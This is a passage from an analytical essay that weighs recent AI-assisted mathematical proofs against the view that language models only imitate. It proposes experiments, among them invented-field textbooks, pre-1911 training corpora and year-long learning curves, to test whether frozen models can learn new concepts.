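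He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he found no errors in his checks, one of which used a second, independently written checker. The theorem is proved, but Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to tell whether it contains new concepts. Williams reports that Terence Tao had said in March that a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which sounds more like a new connection.

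Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Byrnes uses "knowledge" to mean concepts that people can think with. By that standard, people have gained a fact from the proof but not yet much knowledge, though those 17 million lines could contain a new concept that no one has noticed.

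### Search with a reliable checker

In 1903, the mathematician Frank Cole showed that

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

A program that divides by each odd number would find this factor after about 97 million divisions, which would take a few seconds. In 1902 that would have been a discovery, but making it would not have changed the program. Such a discovery requires only a supply of candidates and a reliable way to check them.

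A language model supplies much better candidates, because it was trained on what mathematicians usually try. If a field has a thousand standard techniques, there are 10¹⁵ ways to apply five of them in order, and people have tried hardly any. A system that only imitated individual techniques could therefore still prove a new theorem, provided something could check which sequences worked. Other agents did the checking for the cycle double cover, and Lean did it for the Riemann hypothesis.

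Bloom's explanation of the cycle double cover result is consistent with this. He imagines a mathematician trying the natural labelling, seeing the algebra fail and moving on, whereas the AI "does not get discouraged and keeps trying small variations". If one variation in a thousand works, someone who tries ten has a 1% chance of success, and a system that tries five thousand has a chance above 99%. Bloom compares the proof to a result from May, when OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Paul Erdős's famous conjecture about pairs of points one unit apart. Both problems turned out to be much easier than expected. He also points out that AI companies try many open problems and report only their successes, so outsiders can't tell how often the method fails.

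A defender can reply that much human discovery works the same way. If a graduate student had found the cycle double cover proof, nobody would have called her an imitator just because its ingredients dated from the 1970s. Mathematicians also spend much of their time combining known methods, trying things that fail and keeping what survives checking. Most working scientists don't meet a standard that counts only new concepts as discoveries.

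This reply rebuts the charge that models only reproduce what people have already done, but it does less to show that they are general learners. After a month on the problem, the student would be a better graph theorist, whereas the model's weights did not change. The model did learn in context during the search, because the prompt made it keep a list of approaches and mark the ones that were blocked, but that learning did not last beyond the task.

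### Discoveries that build on discoveries

Accumulating knowledge means using an earlier discovery to make a later one. AI results have begun to build on earlier ones, though mostly ones from different systems. Mowshowitz thinks the first entry in Alpöge's timeline, a determinant related to Stepanov's method, is a result OpenAI announced on 6 October. If he is right, OpenAI's result contributed to another company's AI result within six weeks.

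*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a longer chain of this kind. Donald Knuth's problem involves a grid of *m* × *m* × *m* points joined by one-way edges that wrap around at the sides. The question is whether one can divide all the edges into three loops that each visit every point once. For even *m*, GPT-5.3-Codex found an intricate way to do this, and GPT-5.4 Pro later helped prove that it worked. Then a group of AI agents found a much simpler way and tested it up to *m* = 2,000. A further project produced a second simple construction and draft proofs of both, 46 and 75 pages long.

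People can also build on the models' results. Oum (2026), in *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI*, notes that the proof immediately implies a 1980 conjecture about how few loops certain graphs need, because three mathematicians had already proved that conjecture for every such graph with a double cover. The model's proof sorts the loops into eight groups, and a related conjecture that five are enough is still open.

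Claude helped to write the Riemann proof and then to shorten it. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000, and the new version also passed Rubinstein's checks. This improved an existing proof but did not lead to a new theorem. In August, Claude had raised a lower bound on a related question from 41.6% to 67.2%. This probably wasn't a step towards the November proof, since Anthropic said at the time that it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*.

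In most of these cases, the earlier result reached the later system as text. Human science also accumulates this way from one generation to the next, so the process is real and may go far. But general learning also requires the learner itself to get better at the next problem. Showing that would require giving a model a new problem with and without its own earlier discoveries and measuring how much they improve its learning. The published accounts of these proofs contain no such comparison.

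Alpöge's project may come closest. His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, and by the end Claude was presumably reasoning with constructions that had not existed at the start. If Claude could learn them only from its notes, that would count against Byrnes's view that a frozen model can't learn a new concept from notes. But Alpöge was there throughout and may have provided the continuity himself.

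### Work that nobody can check quickly

Proofs are unusual in that a computer can check them. Williams thinks the intelligence behind the Riemann proof might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. Models could then solve the hardest problems in those subjects and still struggle to plan a wedding. Patel did find in 2025 that models' help with his podcast stayed at five out of ten, but those models are now old.

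One reason to expect such a difference is that search helps only if something can recognise a better answer. Suppose a model's drafts of a report are equally likely to deserve any mark from 40 to 90. A perfect judge choosing from a hundred drafts would usually find one worth almost 90, but a judge that can't tell them apart would pick one worth 65 on average, the same as a single draft.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. It was published ten days before the Riemann proof, which made AI look even stronger on verifiable tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is far more alarmed about AI than they are, makes a similar distinction. Mowshowitz quotes his prediction that the methods behind the proof will "make AI very good at anything you can definitely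 test", including the work of improving AI. Developers also use checkable rewards to train models, so the gap could keep growing.

The boundary between checkable and open-ended work isn't perfectly sharp. Claude was asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, but the attempt produced its August result. According to Anthropic, Claude volunteered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Deciding that a failed attempt contains something worth publishing is an open-ended judgement that no checker could have made. This is only one example, though, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, chose it.

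### Hunches

An older argument for thinking the gap will last comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and he thought scientists depend on such knowledge to choose their problems. A biologist with twenty years in the laboratory has a feeling for which odd results are mistakes and which deserve a year of work. Much of that feeling comes from failed experiments that nobody published, so a model can't get it by reading. If Polanyi is right, a system that doesn't learn from its own experience will lack this knowledge.

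Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof supports this, because he chose the direction. He also wrote that he had a strong intuition that the proof would get much simpler, and five days later Sernau's version was less than a hundredth as long. But Claude came up with the chain of √X theta lifts, which also looks like a good hunch.

Experts' hunches can also mislead them. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Claude did no better, giving a 0.05% probability of such a proof within a 40-day window. In Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT says that people may spend less time on a problem with a reputation for being hard, which helps it keep that reputation. If Bloom is right about the cycle double cover, mathematicians may have missed the proof for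 forty years because they felt the simple approach wouldn't work.

A sense of what is worth trying matters most when each attempt takes a long time. OpenAI could let 64 agents follow bad ideas and lose only an hour. The plant-disease researcher waits a season or more to find out whether she was right, so she can test only a few dozen ideas that way in her career.

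## Which experiments could tell a general learner from an imitator?

Most of the evidence so far leaves both sides with an explanation. When a model proves a new theorem, a sceptic can point out that it had read about all the ingredients, and when it fails at a game, a defender can blame the harness. An experiment helps to decide between two views only if they predict different results:

new odds = old odds × P(result if learner) / P(result if imitator)

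Suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to be a general learner or an imitator. If a learner would pass an exam 90% of the time, and an imitator that had read similar questions would pass 75% of the time, a pass moves the odds from even to only 1.2 to 1 in favor of a learner. If the questions were unlike anything in the training data, an imitator might pass only 5% of the time. A pass would then move the odds to 10 to 1, even if a learner passed just half the time.

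Ordinary tests are closer to the first case, because it is very hard to tell what is new to a model trained on trillions of words. Developers usually remove test questions from training data by searching for matching text. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked instead for training items that pose the same problem in other words. They searched a sample of the pretraining data and all the later training data of Olmo 3, a model whose data are public. They found at least one duplicate of this kind for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, and for 76% of a set of competition problems. No standard filter caught more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

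They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, but stayed flat on a related test. That test was so hard for Olmo 3 that it might not have shown an improvement anyway. A developer could in good faith delete every test question from the training data and still end up with a model trained on reworded versions of them. Spiesberger and colleagues write that true hold-out "has never been tried".

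### The unseen textbook

Byrnes has described a thought experiment that would test his view directly. Someone puts a giant textbook into a frozen model's context window. The textbook covers a whole field of science that is wildly different from anything in the training data. Byrnes is certain that the model could not understand the field, criticise it and build on it. Anyone who thinks a long context can replace years of study should expect the model to do at least some of this.

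Suppose a model reads a book with twenty chapters, each of which uses concepts from the one before. The two views differ most about how well it will understand the late chapters. A model that can only look things up should do well on questions about chapter 2 and fail on chapter 20, even though it can quote every definition, while one that forms the concepts as it reads should do almost as well at the end as at the beginning.

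Writing the book is the hard part, because an author who invents a field will probably build it from familiar ideas, and a well-read model could then do well by drawing analogies. Only the author would know whether the model's criticisms were good. If the model failed, a defender could blame models' trouble with very long contexts. People would also need months to learn the field, so comparing the model with humans would be slow and expensive.

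*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried a smaller version. Experts wrote 500 documents full of unfamiliar knowledge, such as the laws of a fictional country or the syntax of a new programming language. The documents averaged 10,400 tokens, about the length of a chapter. Without them, a model solved fewer than 1% of the 1,899 tasks, so nearly all of any higher score must come from reading them. With the documents, ten leading models, now about a year old, solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. The average fell to 11.8% on tasks that required finding a law in experimental data or working within a simulated environment. Many of the failures came from ignoring what the document said, which is a different fault from being unable to understand it.

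In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) asked models to construct a theory as well as apply it. In the simplest of three imaginary worlds, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration. A block reaches full speed the moment someone pushes it and stops when the push ends. An object that falls for twice as long falls twice as far, not four times. The model read twelve observations in everyday language and had to find the rules, state them precisely, predict new cases and look for errors in its own work. It did each step in a new session, with access only to its earlier answers.

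Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each had five attempts in every world. Six of the fifteen attempts passed in the first world and six in a world that follows Aristotle's physics. None passed in a world where every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% a second. There the models nearly always predicted the right direction of change but often calculated its size from ordinary physics, as one would expect of an imitator.

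But the overall pass rates don't show some of the models' success. In the first world, GPT-5.5 found the right rules and made the right predictions every time, and failed three times only because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. If we ignore organisation, nine of the fifteen attempts would have passed. The models were worse at criticism. When an attempt contained an error, the model reported no error at least two-thirds of the time. Zhang tested only models, so we can't tell how often physics students would make the same mistakes.

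### The sealed data centre

In his other thought experiment, Byrnes imagines sealing Amodei's country of geniuses off from the outside world for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual reality to live in. If the geniuses thought as people do, he would expect to find new sciences and new schools of philosophy at the end. He doubts that language models with frozen weights would produce any. A defender can reply that the models would store what they learned in a library. Each generation of agents would read what the last one wrote, as human scientists do, and build new fields from it.

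Nobody has run this experiment, but it might cost less than one would expect. A researcher who thinks at 150 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would think 1.8 billion words in a century, or about 2.4 billion tokens. A model that writes 100 tokens a second would produce that many in nine months. A thousand such researchers would write 2.4 trillion tokens, which would cost $2.4 million at a dollar per million tokens. Rereading the library could make the total many times higher.

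The result would be harder to interpret. The models could experiment only in the virtual world, whose laws programmers had written, so a lack of progress in biology would prove little. Mathematics needs no outside data, but models can make progress there by searching for proofs and checking them. The sociologist of science Harry Collins would expect progress in mathematics but not in biology. In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, he accepts that computers can make discoveries in a closed space, with clean data or fixed rules, including some that people could never make. But he thinks frontier science depends on belonging to a community that can invent new language for problems nobody foresaw. In his view, an AI cut off from practising scientists can't make a genuine scientific discovery. A defender might answer that a thousand agents could become such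 a community.

Judges would also have to decide what counts as a new field, and experts already disagree about single results. Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT considers the AI disproof of Erdős's conjecture a real conceptual advance because it introduced some new small-scale abstractions, according to *AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily. Bloom said the problem had turned out to be much easier than expected.

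A controlled version could avoid much of this argument and wouldn't require agreement about what a field is. Researchers could run two populations of the same model with the same computing power, letting one keep its library and erasing the other's every simulated week. From time to time, they would give both populations the same new problems. If the first population's lead soon stopped growing, its library would be useful only as a reference. If the lead kept growing for years, that would suggest that the population's discoveries were building on one another. A few simulated years might be enough to show the trend.

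### Physics up to 1911

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test of general AI that uses history instead of an invented field. According to 张, he suggested at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 training a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 to see whether it could rediscover general relativity. Einstein completed that theory, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, in 1915.

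A researcher at his company, Zahavy (2026), had already predicted failure in *LLMs can't jump*. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly do the deductive work if it were given Einstein's assumptions, but denies that it could find them. Very few observations suggested that Newton's theory of gravity was wrong. The best known was an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit of one degree in about 8,400 years. Finding patterns in data would therefore not have been enough, and nobody could have deduced the assumptions, because deduction starts from them. Zahavy concludes that the discovery required coming up with a new explanation (*abduction*), and that language models have no mechanism for this.

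If a model trained this way found the theory, that would be strong evidence against him. Failure would be much weaker evidence about general learning, since nearly every physicist alive in 1911 failed too. The cutoff date also helps the model a good deal, because the training data would include two of Einstein's steps toward the theory, special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects.

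Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried an easier version with Machina Mirabilis, a model trained on text from before 1900. He gave it descriptions of phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that had helped Einstein towards general relativity, which is a large hint. 张 reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to light quanta. But it mostly failed, repeating phrases from old physics books without connecting the phenomena. Hla's later model, *GPT-1905*, has 3.29 billion weights and was trained on about 40 billion tokens. Its context window holds only 2,048 tokens, too few for a long derivation.

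In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger model, talkie-1930, which has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Among other things, they tested whether it could learn to program, although it should have known nothing about digital computers. They put examples of Python functions in its context and gave it 100 attempts at each new problem. It did far worse than a model of the same design trained on web text. Every correct program it wrote was a single simple line or a small change to an example. In one case, it saw a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Text from before 1931 can't have taught it Python, so it learned a little from the examples.

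Later knowledge also leaked into talkie's training data because libraries misdate books and publishers add new introductions to old ones. The model knows about the United Nations and the division of Germany, and 张 reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Cleaner data are hard to get. Levine and colleagues found that text scanned with conventional software was only 30% as useful for training as text that people had transcribed, and 70% as useful after simple cleaning. Modern AI transcribers make fewer errors but sometimes insert modern facts. The version of talkie that holds conversations also learned from Claude's judgements of its answers, and the programmer Simon Willison writes in *Introducing talkie* (2026) that this makes it less purely historical.

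Leakage is easy to underestimate in a weak model. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests whether models of this kind can recall 2,344 historical events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff reveals leakage, but a wrong answer is evidence against leakage only if the model can recall events from before the cutoff.

Small size also makes failures hard to interpret. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past, which should suit talkie. When the models had to write their own answers, talkie's conversational version scored 22.6 on knowledge questions, against 98.2 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. If talkie failed to discover a theory, the most likely reason would be that it is a weak model. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text. In September, *Time Machine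 Experiments* (2026) still listed talkie among the largest models of its kind, and no larger successor was known by early December. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), an October project on Polish text from before 1918, produced models with at most 349 million weights.

Even a model the size of GPT-3 would lack the reinforcement learning that the models of 2026 rely on so heavily. Adding it would require thousands of exercises that don't give away any physics from after 1911. *Time Machine Experiments* warns that telling a modern model to forget everything after that year doesn't reliably remove the later knowledge. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn known discoveries into puzzles with the technical terms taken out, but a modern model might still recognise the discovery.

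Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, removed one concept from the training data instead of a whole period. They trained networks the size of GPT-2 on English text with no arithmetic in it, and then on 10,000 sums that never had zero as a term or as the answer. The symbol 0 appeared only inside numbers such as 10. The networks could not reliably handle problems such as 3 − 3 or 2 + 6 + 0, but networks trained without a different digit had no such trouble. Training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero improved the results substantially, and networks trained on English first needed about half as many examples as those that were not.

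So these small networks could learn the concept of zero but not discover it. Most people also learn about zero from someone else. About 2,400 years passed between the Babylonians' use of a symbol for an empty place and Brahmagupta's definition of zero as a number in AD 628. The number of examples a network needs may therefore be a better test of general learning than whether it can discover the concept unaided.

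### Learning curves over months

A simpler experiment is to give a model a job for a year and see whether it keeps improving, as people in skilled work often do for years. Byrnes thinks a frozen model's notes can't give it new concepts, so he should expect it to improve while it collects useful facts and then level off. A defender should expect it to keep improving as its notes get better. The practice tests described earlier are too short to decide this. The longest series in Continual Learning Bench has 120 problems, and Epoch AI's models played their board game at most 30 times.

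Short tests can miss the difference entirely. Suppose one system's score after *t* weeks is 60*t* / (*t* + 10), which never exceeds 60, and another's is 22.2 × ln(1 + *t* / 3.5), which never stops rising:

| Weeks | System that levels off | System that keeps improving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 40 | 42 |
| 50 | 50 | 61 |
| 100 | 55 | 75 |

After ten weeks the two are indistinguishable, and even after twenty the gap could be noise.

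A year-long test could give misleading results if the developer replaced the model halfway through, if the job were so simple that a person would level off too, or if the later work were easier. Each month, the examiners should therefore compare the system with a fresh copy on the same new problems to measure how much it has gained from learning. To test directly whether earlier learning helps with later learning, they could also introduce a new, related subject after six months and see whether the system learns it faster than the fresh copy.

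They could add a third system that updates its weights as it works. If it kept improving while the frozen one levelled off, Byrnes would be right about frozen weights, but deep learning would still have produced the better learner. If both kept improving at the same rate, that would be strong evidence against his argument.

### Rules for a fair test

All four designs need much the same safeguards:

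1. **The examiners create the novelty.** They should invent the material, or control everything the model has trained on, as Zeng, Griffiths and Lake did. They should also give the questions to a model that hasn't seen the material. If it can answer them, the material isn't new.
2. **Similar people take the same test.** They need the same materials, a similar number of attempts and enough time to study. Without them, nobody knows whether a score of 24% is poor or whether the test is just very hard.
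3. **A system without the experience serves as a control.** It should have the same model, harness and computing power as the one being tested.
4. **Outside help is limited and recorded.** A general-purpose harness is fair if any customer could use it for other work. Hints such as Einstein's lift are not, unless the human group gets them as well. The record should also cover any training the developer does on similar tasks once the design is public.
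5. **Both sides commit themselves in advance.** They should state what result they expect, what would change their minds and which faults in the set-up would excuse a failure.

Zhang shows how to enforce the last rule. Before collecting any data for a world, he saved his predictions, prompts and marking criteria in a file and recorded a digital fingerprint of it, so any later change would be obvious. His study also shows why the two sides should agree on the number of attempts. Each model had only five attempts in each world, and a model that succeeds 45% of the time would fail all five in about one in twenty experiments.

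In the textbook experiment, the two sides might agree that the model has learned the field if its answers on the last five chapters are as good as those of students who have spent a year on the book, and if the book's authors, marking without knowing who wrote what, rate its proposed extensions as highly as the students'. Byrnes would have to accept in advance that such a result could not be called looking things up. A defender of deep learning would have to accept that the model had not learned the field if it did well on the early chapters but failed on the late ones, despite having the whole book in its context and no time limit.
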